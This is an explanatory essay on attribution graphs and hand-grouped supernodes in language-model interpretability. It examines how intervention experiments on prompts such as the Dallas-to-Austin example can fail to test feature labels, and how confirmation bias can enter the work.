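# Hand-built supernodes and the risk of confirmation bias in validating attribution graphs

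## How features are grouped into supernodes

An attribution graph maps part of the computation a language model performs to produce one output from one prompt. It links features, which are small internal units of the model, with arrows that represent the effect of one feature on another. Even a short prompt can yield hundreds of features, too many for a reader to take in, so researchers sort the important ones by hand into named groups called supernodes, such as "Texas" or "say Austin", and reason about the groups. To test their account of the model, they suppress or amplify all the features in a supernode together and check whether the output changes as they expected.

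This procedure comes from *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025. It allows one person to choose the features, name the groups and judge the result. This can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. The degree of risk depends on how researchers build the groups and carry out the tests.

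### Features and transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

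The MLP's own neurons would be the obvious units to study, but a typical neuron fires in response to many unrelated concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which describes an open-source library for building attribution graphs, give the likely reason: models have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. So researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the MLP's output from its input by way of a much larger set of units, often 32 times as many as there are input numbers. Only a few of these units are active at a time. Each unit is a feature. For an input h, the transcoder computes

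z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and then the estimated output W_dec z + b_dec.

The function f rules out negative values, and z lists the activations of all the features. A feature's encoder vector, its row in W_enc, determines what it responds to, and its decoder vector, its column in W_dec, determines what it adds to the output. Training reduces the error of the estimate and keeps the number of active features low. Neither goal requires features to be interpretable. Researchers have found that many features respond to a pattern a person can recognise, but there are plenty of exceptions.

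A per-layer transcoder imitates the MLP of one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a commercial Anthropic model at the time.

A replacement model uses the CLT in place of the original model's MLPs. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. That is too loose a fit to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add a fixed error term at each layer and position to make up for whatever the CLT failed to reproduce, and they hold the attention patterns and normalisation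 scaling factors at their values from the original run. The activations and logits on that prompt then match the original's exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so the original may still compute the same values in a different way. The later tests therefore intervene on the original model.

### Nodes, edges and pruning

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features (each at a particular token position), the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. With attention and normalisation held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the input of another is linear, so a single number captures it. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

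A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t).

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's input, summed over every linear path from the source's decoder vector to the target's encoder vector. If the source's activation is 4 and w is 0.5, the edge weight is 2. The weights of all edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation threshold. By default, the graph doesn't show why attention moved information from one position to another, and it omits inactive features even where their inactivity mattered.

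Roughly a hundred features are active at each token position, and a graph can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the edge weights and scales them so that the edges into each node sum to 1, which gives a matrix N. N² gives the influence of nodes on each other over two-step paths, and N³ over three-step paths. The sum N + N² + N³ + … covers paths of every length and equals (I − N)⁻¹ − I. The algorithm uses this sum to rank nodes by their influence on the output, and keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total. It then prunes the edges in a similar way.

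This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The threshold sets how much influence to keep, not how many nodes, so many features survive when each carries a small share of the influence. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report about 585 features in denser graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, at a threshold of 70 percent, which keeps fewer nodes than the default of 80 percent.

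### From single features to a named group

Ameisen and colleagues use an invented acronym to explain how they group features into supernodes by hand. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the text with "DAG".

The researcher first labels each feature by reading snippets of text on which it is most active, along with some on which it is weakly active, and by looking at the tokens it most promotes and suppresses in the output. Features in early layers tend to be easy to label, since many respond to one word or a few related words. Features in late layers that promote a particular token also tend to be easy, and they get names of the form "say X". The middle layers hold more abstract features, and for these the researcher may also look at which other features each one connects to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels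 written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

Human labels can also be wrong. While studying addition, the team mistook one feature for a detector of sums ending in 5 because of what followed it in the text examples. It responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The team could check addition features unusually well because it could plot a feature's activity over all 10,000 problems with operands from 0 to 99. There is no such complete list of cases for features related to refusals or US states.

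The next step after reading the features is to merge related ones. In the acronym graph, three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Those differences might be worth keeping in a general map of the model, but for this prompt all that matters is that the word starts with a D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call such a shared aspect a facet, and they merge the three features into one supernode labelled "Digital". In the same graph, the supernode "say D_" has six members and "say _A" has one.

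The researchers group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output tokens, or have similar incoming or outgoing edges, "depending on the facet which is important for the claim we are making". They also generally prefer that members of a supernode promote each other and that their effects on later nodes have the same sign. A graph therefore has no single correct grouping. The researchers have a claim about the mechanism in mind before they finish grouping, and this claim helps determine which features they put together.

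A supernode can also include features that have no single clear meaning. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains features for the name "Michael", a feature for the token pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and features that respond to both Michael Jordan and unrelated things. One of these last features is more active on the word "synergy" than on the basketball player. Ameisen and colleagues include such features as long as they share a facet relevant to the prompt. The supernode's label therefore describes what its features have in common on this prompt, and may poorly describe what any one of them does elsewhere.

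The team tried to automate the grouping by clustering features on their decoder vectors or on the graph's table of edges, but no automatic method covered the range of groupings their claims required. They call the manual process "inherently somewhat subjective". They did not measure how coherent their groups were, so readers have to judge this for themselves.

In the circuit-tracer interface, which uses the same front end, a user pins the nodes that seem important, labels each one and combines some of them into supernodes. Annotating a full graph can take a researcher one to two hours. In 15 hand-annotated Gemma-2-2B graphs that come with the library, Patel and colleagues counted an average of 33.7 grouped features in 6.6 groups per graph, so most of the features left after pruning are not in any supernode. Patel and colleagues have an automatic grouping method, and *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and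 colleagues, 2026) and *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) present others.

### Why single features are not enough

Supernodes make graphs readable, but Ameisen and colleagues also group features because many of them seem to play nearly the same role in a graph. This suggests that each feature contributes only partially to some component of the mechanism, so a researcher who looks at one feature alone sees only part of that component.

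Researchers group features partly because of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a person would expect one broad one. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and the features became less general as the CLT grew. Researchers compensate by manually joining narrow features into a supernode at the level of abstraction they care about.

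Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this fix has drawbacks. Grouping probably loses information, and it makes it hard to study whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to another, because a different subset of the relevant features may be active on the next prompt. A "say 'during'" supernode built on one of the twelve prompts would not have the same members as one built on another.

After grouping the features, researchers can redraw the graph with supernodes as its nodes. To calculate the edge between two supernodes, they add up the normalised edges from the source group to each feature in the target group, then average these sums, giving more weight to features that receive more of their input from outside their own group. Each arrow in a published diagram therefore summarises many small edges, and its strength depends on which features the researcher put in each supernode.

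### Intervening on a supernode

In a supernode intervention, researchers change the activations of all the group's features at once and measure the downstream effects. The simplest form multiplies each activation by a steering factor M. A factor of 0 removes the feature, 2 doubles it, and −1 reverses it, so that an activation of 4 becomes −4, although features never take negative values by themselves. Ameisen and colleagues used −1 for the main tests in the acronym study. At that strength, suppressing the one-feature group "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output, but the effect was clear at −5.

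In circuit-tracer, an intervention is a list of entries, each giving a layer, a token position, a feature's index and the new value for its activation. The computation doesn't use a supernode's label, so renaming "Digital" would not change the result.

A CLT feature contributes to many layers, so the researcher has to decide at which layers to apply the change. Adding the altered contribution at every layer during a run risks counting its effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 contributes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the activity in layer 2 may help cause the activity in layer 3. Changing layer 2 would then already alter layer 3, and a separate change to layer 3 would count the same effect again.

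Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher picks a range of layers, and the software first computes the MLP outputs in that range with the altered activations. It then fixes the outputs at those values and runs the model forward from the last layer of the range, so the intervention cannot set off further changes in the MLP outputs within the range. Later layers respond freely, except that attention patterns stay as they were in the undisturbed run. Freezing attention matches the graph, which also treats attention as given, but prevents the experiment from detecting effects that work by redirecting attention.

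Another way to intervene is iterative patching, which recomputes the features within the range as the change spreads. It captures more of the knock-on effects but accumulates errors, and it is the default in circuit-tracer. Birardi and Paulo instead add scaled decoder vectors to the residual stream and let attention change in response. The researcher chooses the steering factor and, in constrained patching, the range of layers.

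To measure the effect of intervening on a supernode, Ameisen and colleagues compare the total activation of every other supernode with its original value and check the new output token probabilities. In the acronym study, suppressing the features for a word also weakened the features for saying its first letter. The "say DA_" supernode weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the diagram.

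### The Dallas prompt

Much of the work on supernodes uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". Reasoning to the answer takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, and the prompt doesn't mention Texas. A model could take both steps, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found signs of both when they gave Gemma-2-2B a reworded prompt. "Texas" features became active first, then "say Austin" features, while other paths ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

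*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025), a post on the Neuronpedia blog, demonstrates supernode interventions on this prompt. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can generate and annotate attribution graphs. Suppressing the "capital" supernode changed the answer from Austin to Texas. Suppressing the "Texas" supernode instead changed it from Austin to Albany, the capital of New York. Lin considers this "pretty strong evidence" for the two-step account, though not proof. The Albany result fits the account in that the answer is still a state capital, but no one would have predicted Albany from the label "Texas".

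Neuronpedia also hosts a hand-made subgraph for the prompt, which has become a reference point for automatic methods. Its annotator sorted 21 features into five named supernodes, according to Birardi and Paulo's main text, though their appendix says 22. Either figure is less than 2 percent of the 1,182 features in their own lightly pruned graph of the prompt.

Two scores measure how much of the computation such a subgraph covers. Both treat every feature outside the subgraph as part of the error. According to Lindsey and colleagues, removing a feature moves its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position.

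- **Completeness** looks at the edges that arrive at the nodes of the subgraph and asks what fraction of their weight comes from inside the subgraph and not from error. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more. The hand-made Dallas subgraph scores 0.70.
- **Replacement** follows influence all the way from the prompt's tokens to the output and asks what fraction of the total passes through the grouped features. Here the subgraph scores 0.30.

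The replacement score is stricter than completeness because it counts a path only if the whole path stays within the subgraph, while completeness gives credit for each well-explained step. On the replacement score, about 70 percent of the influence on the answer comes from something the five supernodes leave out. That does not make the grouping wrong. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not compute such scores for the simplified diagrams they publish, because those diagrams often omit parts of the graph that are necessary but that the annotator considers dull, such as features that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem.

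## What an intervention on a supernode tests: the features, the name or the circuit

A supernode diagram combines several claims, and one intervention rarely tests all of them. In a diagram of the Dallas prompt, for example, an arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" implies that certain features affect the answer, that they act as a unit, that "Texas" describes what they represent, and that they affect the answer through the features for saying "Austin". The features could affect the answer separately rather than as a unit, or they could act as a unit but be mislabeled.

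### Four claims in one diagram

The claim that the features affect the output is the easiest to test. If "Austin" becomes less likely when a researcher suppresses the features in the original model, they have an effect. If nothing changes, either they have no effect or other parts of the model compensate. Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting features to 0 was not enough to change the output meaningfully, so they used negative multiples of the original values. They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only partly. But a negative multiple also adds the opposite of the feature's usual contribution. A result that appears only at −5 times the original value therefore shows that the output is sensitive to the feature's direction in the residual stream, but not how much the model was relying on the feature. Scores for whole circuits also depend on how researchers ablate,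 or disable, parts of the model, according to a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues cited in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on the statistics of such experiments.

A large effect from removing a whole supernode doesn't show that its features act as a unit. Suppose a supernode has five features, and removing each one alone changes the logit of the answer by −2.0, −0.1, 0, +0.1 and −0.1. If the effects add up, removing all five changes the logit by −2.1, which reduces the odds of the answer to about 12 percent of what they were. Removing only the first feature reduces them to about 14 percent. The other four together change the logit by only −0.1, and removing the one with the +0.1 effect makes the answer slightly more likely.

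A researcher who only suppresses the whole group sees −2.1 and cannot tell this case from one in which all five features contribute equally. Suppressing each feature separately would distinguish the two. The claim that the group acts as a unit is supported if most members affect the answer and the downstream features in the same direction. It is also supported if removing any one member does little but removing them all does a lot, as expected when features compensate for each other. The claim is weaker if one member accounts for nearly the whole effect, or if members have opposite effects.

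Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe a real-model example close to the toy case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary lab notes. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active CLT features in similar middle layers. Both responded to coding contexts about the colour green and promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other didn't change the answer. By the usual criteria, both features belong in a supernode called "green", and suppressing that supernode would very likely count as a success.

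Labeling a supernode "Texas" means claiming that its features represent Texas, not something that merely accompanies Texas on this prompt. Evidence for the label has to come from cases where other plausible labels would lead us to expect different results. It would count against "Texas" if suppressing the features disturbed answers about Florida as much as answers about Texas, or didn't affect answers about Houston.

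The arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" is right only if "Texas" affects the answer through "say Austin". Both groups of features could affect the answer without this being true. A researcher can check by suppressing "Texas" while holding the "say Austin" features at their original values. If most of the effect on the answer disappears, the model uses the route the arrow describes. If the answer changes as much as it does when only "Texas" is suppressed, the effect takes some other path.

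Suppressing supernodes one at a time mainly tests whether they are necessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls a circuit causally necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and causally sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it runs on values from a corrupted reference prompt. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity a somewhat restrictive standard, because several mechanisms often contribute to one answer in parallel and the model can manage without any one of them. A weak effect from suppressing a supernode therefore doesn't rule out an arrow in the graph.

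A strong effect can also be uninformative. With attention frozen, the experiment nearly always confirms a direct arrow between two features, because the intervention changes the source's contribution along the same fixed linear paths that determine the arrow's weight. If the last patched layer is the one where the target feature takes its input, agreement is guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues note that if feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token, then suppressing A automatically weakens B. The informative test is whether C and the token respond as the graph implies.

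### Why the result does not depend on the name

No such shortcut helps with the label. The argument has four steps:

1. The result of an intervention depends on the model, the prompt, the chosen features, their new activations and the range of layers. The name is not among the inputs.
2. Two researchers who choose the same features and settings therefore get the same result, whatever names they have written on the group.
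3. A result favours one name over another only if it is more likely under that name than under the other.
4. So a successful intervention favours "Texas" over a rival name only if the two names lead to different predictions about that intervention.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. Write T for "the features represent Texas", S for "the features represent southern states" and r for the result. Then

P(T | r) / P(S | r) = [P(T) / P(S)] × [P(r | T) / P(r | S)].

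If the result is equally likely under both names, the last factor is 1, and the experiment does not change the odds between the names, however large the effect on the output.

One objection to step 1 is that the name does influence the result, because the researcher had Texas in mind when choosing the features. Someone looking for southern states would have picked a somewhat different set and gotten different numbers. The objection is fair, and a success does give some support to the idea that guided the selection. How much depends on how features chosen in other ways perform. But once the set is fixed, the result is the same under every candidate name, so it can't show which name fits best.

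"Southern states" is a realistic rival name. Patel and colleagues use the Dallas prompt to illustrate how finely to group features, with the surrounding southern states perhaps merged into one supernode while Texas keeps its own. Another rival is "where Dallas is", for features that carry information specifically about Dallas's location. The table gives the predictions that follow from each name when a researcher suppresses the group and asks for the capital of the state that contains a given city.

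| City in the prompt | "Texas" | "Southern states" | "Where Dallas is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Austin becomes less likely | Austin becomes less likely | Austin becomes less likely |
| Houston | Austin becomes less likely | Austin becomes less likely | Little or no change |
| Miami | Little or no change to Tallahassee | Tallahassee becomes less likely | Little or no change |

Lin's demonstration on Neuronpedia belongs in the top row, where the result can't distinguish between the names. Even the new answer, Albany, doesn't support "Texas" over the alternatives, because a researcher who had called the group "southern states" could point out that the model switched to a northern capital.

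Running the same test on more prompts doesn't establish that a supernode's name is accurate. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Doubling the activations of the supernode for the intermediate step made the correct answer more likely, and setting them to 0 made it less likely, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. This is good evidence that such groups influence the answer well beyond one example. But a group of "southern states" features would also make "Austin" more likely when amplified and less likely when suppressed.

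A steering factor multiplies the existing activation, so a feature at 0 stays at 0. This matters for the tests in the lower rows of the table. If most of the "Texas" features are inactive on the Houston prompt, suppressing them does nothing, but their inactivity is evidence against the name even without an intervention.

Goel and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on the "green" feature that had no effect on the grass question. They found that many of the later features it connects to concern hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When they asked for the hex code of green and steered the feature negatively, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The name "green" fits this result but does not explain why the feature had no effect on the grass question, whereas "green as a hex code" explains both. The test covers only one feature and two prompts,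 and the team wrote the second prompt to suit the new name.

They also checked how well the usual evidence for a label predicts what a feature does. They assembled ten sets of three to five similar-looking features. In each set, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt under negative steering. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each set by how likely they were to be that one. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the text examples for each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the output tokens each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, and adding the downstream features as well improved it to 0.355. They chose features that looked alike, so the test was harder than ordinary labelling. Still, researchers base their hand-written labels largely on text examples and promoted tokens, and here that evidence was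 little better than chance at identifying the feature that changed the answer.

### The acronym, Michael Jordan and addition prompts

Ameisen and colleagues report supernode interventions for three case studies, and the results support the four claims to different degrees.

In the acronym study, the team reversed the activations of each supernode in turn, using the range of layers that most reduced the probability of "DAG". The results show that most groups affect the output, but they are weaker evidence that the groups act as units, since the team usually changed all the members together. The exception is "Analytics", where they steered each feature separately. In the graph, these features contribute to the answer mainly through groups in layer 13 and later, such as "say DAG". The team therefore expected the effect to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the patched range extended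 towards the last layer, because constrained patching prevents later groups within the range from responding. This is one of the study's better tests of a route, because the effect should shrink only if it depends on later MLP layers. However, it does not show that the features in the named groups are the ones that matter in those layers.

The names in the acronym diagram remain largely untested. Suppressing the "Digital" supernode weakened the features for saying D, but this result would also fit the name "word beginning with D". Distinguishing between the two names would require a prompt where the word's meaning matters, or one with another D-word in the same position.

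The 18-layer model completes the Michael Jordan prompt with "basketball" at 65 percent confidence. The diagram for this prompt has two parallel paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from the "Michael Jordan" group to features related to basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". Suppressing either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" had a large effect on the answer and a comparatively small effect on the other group. Suppressing the intermediate "basketball discussion" group also had a large effect on the answer.

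If the two groups formed a single chain, suppressing the earlier one should have weakened the later one considerably, so the small effects support separate paths. The experiment doesn't establish that "Michael Jordan" works through "basketball discussion", because each group could affect the answer on its own. To test this, the team would have had to hold the basketball features fixed while suppressing the Jordan features. The name "Michael Jordan" is also imprecise, since the group includes features for other celebrities. The name "famous athlete" would have predicted the same drop in "basketball", and testing a prompt about a famous footballer could show which name fits better.

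The addition study has the most detailed results. The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the problem 36 + 59 and found one pathway that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 or 9 weakened the whole last-digit pathway, including the "_6 + _9" group and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for numbers around 30 or around 59 weakened the size estimate but not the last-digit pathway. Since either kind of pathway can be weakened without much effect on the other, these results are evidence against a single process computing the whole sum.

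When the team suppressed "_6", the model output 98 with high confidence instead of 95. This may be because, without the 6, the model adds 9 to itself, which gives a last digit of 8, while the other pathways keep the answer in the nineties. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should make the model add 6 to itself and output 92, but it output 91. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

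A broader prediction, that the last digit would change and the tens digit would stay at 9, held both times. The specific story matched only one of the two answers, which is weak evidence for it. If each intervention had replaced the 5 with one of the nine other digits at random, at least one of the two answers would have matched the story about 21 percent of the time. Readers who saw only the 98 would reasonably have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

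An intervention could fail to expose a wrong name. For example, the team at first took the "_6 + _9" feature for a detector of sums ending in 5. On 36 + 59, suppressing the feature should disturb the final 5 under either name. On 37 + 58, which also makes 95, suppressing it should have an effect only if it detects sums ending in 5. The team's plots show each feature's activity for every pair of numbers, including pairs like this one that distinguish the two names. The evidence for the names in the addition diagram therefore comes mainly from those plots, and much less from the interventions.

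### Tests of faithfulness without hand-made groups

All these results depend on groups the team made by hand. The team also used methods without supernodes or labels to test mechanistic faithfulness, the extent to which the original model uses the mechanisms in the graph.

In one test of single features, the team ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score, which counts all paths through the graph, predicted the size of the change better than the weight of its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. The graph's multi-step paths therefore carry information about the original model.

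The team also tested pairs of features, again using 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in the graph, recorded the change in every feature downstream, and compared the size of each change with the influence the graph assigned to the pair. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 for identical rankings, was 0.72. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence score and no effect, or the reverse.

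This makes it more likely that an arrow in a graph is real. But the comparison uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graph has the correct sign for an effect. Some of the pairs also involve direct effects that the method nearly guarantees, because the team patched each feature's own layer and the two after it.

The least favourable results come from comparing the local replacement model with the original. The team disturbed both models in the same way, for example by changing an early feature or adding a random vector to the residual stream, and compared how their internal states changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions.

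An intervention tests the arrows through its knock-on effects, which occur several layers downstream, where the replacement model is least reliable. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because they mostly change whole supernodes and check whether other groups go up or down. They write that ideally one should be able to predict the effect of any feature at any layer on any other.

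Such tests have to take place in the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, explains that an intervention in the replacement model agrees with the graph by definition, because the graph came from that model. Independent evidence of faithfulness is scarce. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found no standalone audit of the faithfulness of CLTs or attribution graphs comparable to those for sparse autoencoders, an older method of extracting features.

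### What a whole pattern of effects adds

Defenders of supernode interventions can reply that researchers check many effects, not just one. A diagram with ten supernodes gives dozens of predictions about which supernodes will weaken and which will not, and a wrong account is unlikely to get most of them right.

The best example is the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied with the same method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The model's answers also changed sensibly. It named other state capitals without "Dallas" and gave completions that were not capitals without "say a capital". The predictions of no effect are important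 because general damage to the model would have weakened everything. The team also chose its labels and groups before measuring the effects, so it could not have fitted them to this pattern.

This is good evidence against accounts that connect the groups differently. If the model went straight from Dallas to Austin without using the "Texas" features, suppressing them should not have affected the answer. The pattern also gives the names some support, because each group's links to the others limit what it could represent. A group that depends on "Dallas", contributes to "say Austin" and is unaffected by "capital" is unlikely to represent something unrelated, such as basketball.

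Counting correct predictions overstates the evidence. Suppose a diagram yields twelve predictions, each with an even chance of coming true by luck. If they were independent, the chance of all twelve coming true would be one in 4,096. If eight of them concern direct effects that the method guarantees, only four can fail, and the chance rises to one in 16. Those four are also unlikely to be independent, since anything that weakens "Texas" will tend to weaken "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some of their confirmations are trivial because the method guarantees them, and they regard the effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

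The argument is weakest when a rival name for the supernode implies the same arrows. A supernode for "where Dallas is" would also depend on "Dallas", contribute to "say Austin" and have no connection to "capital". Every result in the pattern is as likely under that name as under "Texas", so more results of the same kind don't help us choose between them.

Lindsey and colleagues also tried an entity swap, in which they took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, activated them on the Dallas prompt and suppressed "Texas". The model then output "Sacramento". This result is more specific than a drop in the probability of "Austin", and it is hard to reconcile with a broad name such as "western states" for the California group. It is weaker evidence about the "Texas" group, because the new answer comes from the added features, and the suppressed ones only have to stop promoting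 "Austin".

### Interchange interventions as a test of the label

Geiger and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and developed the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The researcher has to state the hypothesis as a small causal model before testing it. For the Dallas prompt, the causal model could have three variables, city, state and capital, where the city determines the state and the state determines the capital. The researcher then specifies which part of the network corresponds to each variable, a mapping that Geiger and colleagues call an alignment.

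A supernode called "Texas" covers only one value of the variable "state". The part aligned with that variable must also include the features for California, Florida and every other state in the test.

The test uses two prompts, for example a base that mentions Dallas and a source that mentions Oakland. The researcher runs the network on the source prompt, records the activations of all the "state" features, and then runs the network on the base prompt with those features fixed at the recorded values. The Texas features drop to their level on the Oakland prompt, presumably 0 or close to it, and the California features rise to theirs. Making the same change in the small causal model sets the state to California, which gives Sacramento, and the network should give the same answer.

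For a base b and a source s, write N(b, s) for the network's answer after this exchange and C(b, s) for the causal model's answer. As *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) sets out, the causal model is an abstraction of the network if

N(b, s) = C(b, s) for every pair of b and s.

This differs from an entity swap in two ways. First, every value comes from a real run, so there is no steering factor to choose. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that such interventions may be more natural for neural networks than setting variables to arbitrary values. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, sometimes had to inject features more strongly to change the answer, particularly when the new features did not represent a US state. Second, the hypothesis has to produce the right answer for every pair, including those where nothing should change.

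Those pairs are useful for testing names. With Dallas as the base and Houston as the source, the state is the same, so the answer should remain Austin. With Miami as the source, it should become Tallahassee. If the features represented only a region of the country, the Miami exchange would leave the answer at Austin, because both cities are in the South. A different pair is needed to rule out the name "where Dallas is". With Oakland as the base and Houston as the source, features specific to Dallas would be inactive in both runs, so exchanging them should not change the answer to Austin.

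*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related method called causal scrubbing. This method replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, as Dallas and Houston are here, and checks that the model's behaviour stays the same.

Even this test can distinguish between two names only if the researcher has chosen prompts for which they imply different answers. If the features represented the city rather than the state, all the exchanges about capitals would still give the same answers, because the city determines the state. A question about the city's mayor would distinguish the two, because exchanging the features should change the answer only if they represent the city.

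An intervention can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes an "interpretability illusion" that Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024. Swapping part of a network's activations can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. The swapped part then appears to carry the information, although the model does not use it that way in ordinary runs. Geiger and colleagues distinguish three levels of interpretive claim, and Birardi and Paulo make only the lower two, even after running tens of thousands of entity swaps. The highest level would mean having fully identified the variables the model computes with.

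## How expectation and selection can shape the groups and the tests

A researcher's expectations can influence every step of a supernode study, from choosing the prompt to judging the result. A study can also go wrong when nobody has a favourite hypothesis, because people make mistakes and some ways of selecting data exaggerate a result.

### Confirmation bias and other sources of error

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) distinguishes the bias from deliberate case-building. Someone with confirmation bias builds a one-sided case without noticing, whereas a lawyer does it on purpose. Nickerson also distinguishes a motivated form, in which people protect a belief they value, from an unmotivated form, which appears even when they have nothing at stake. Both could affect someone who traces circuits, because a tidy diagram is easier to publish and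 a hypothesis can direct a researcher's attention even if they would happily give it up.

People often ask how well a result fits their own hypothesis and forget to ask how well it fits the alternatives. A researcher makes this mistake by counting a drop in the probability of "Austin" as support for the name "Texas" when the name "southern states" predicts the same drop. People also scrutinise unwelcome evidence more closely. A researcher may accept the result at once if "Austin" becomes less likely, but suspect that the steering factor was too small if nothing happens. Memory can add to the bias. Nickerson cites experiments by Kuhn in which children and young adults remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it did.

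Circular analysis means using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. It can happen even when no one expects a particular result. If a program finds the 20 most active neurons in a noisy recording and then averages their activity in that same recording, the average will be higher than their usual activity.

Researcher degrees of freedom are choices that affect the result and could reasonably have been made differently. They make bias possible but are not biases themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, cites a neuroscience project in which different research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results, though all of them could have been acting in good faith.

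An honest error, such as the label Ameisen and colleagues first gave the "_6 + _9" feature, can look like bias to outsiders. Nothing suggests they preferred that label, and they published the mistake. Unlike confirmation bias, which favours the expected result, errors like this can favour any result. Bias can still affect which errors survive, because researchers who recheck only their surprising results will fix the bugs that produced surprises and keep the bugs that produced what they expected.

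One study can have several of these problems at once. Suppose a researcher tries eight layer ranges, reports the one with the largest effect, and stops looking because the result now matches the diagram. The choice among eight ranges is a degree of freedom. Choosing the range by its effect and then reporting that effect is circular. Stopping because the result matches the diagram may reflect confirmation bias.

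### The 2-4-6 task and positive tests

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the best-known experiment on this subject. The experimenter tells participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asks them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each triple, the experimenter says whether it fits. Most people soon guess something like "consecutive even numbers" or "increasing by 2" and propose triples such as 6, 8, 10. These triples always fit, because the rule is any three increasing numbers. Only 6 of the 29 participants found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Thirteen reached one wrong conclusion, nine reached two or more, and one reached no conclusion.

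The same problem exists for supernodes. If a group named "Texas" really represents southern states, prompts about Texan cities will all give the expected result, so testing more Texan cities won't reveal the mistake.

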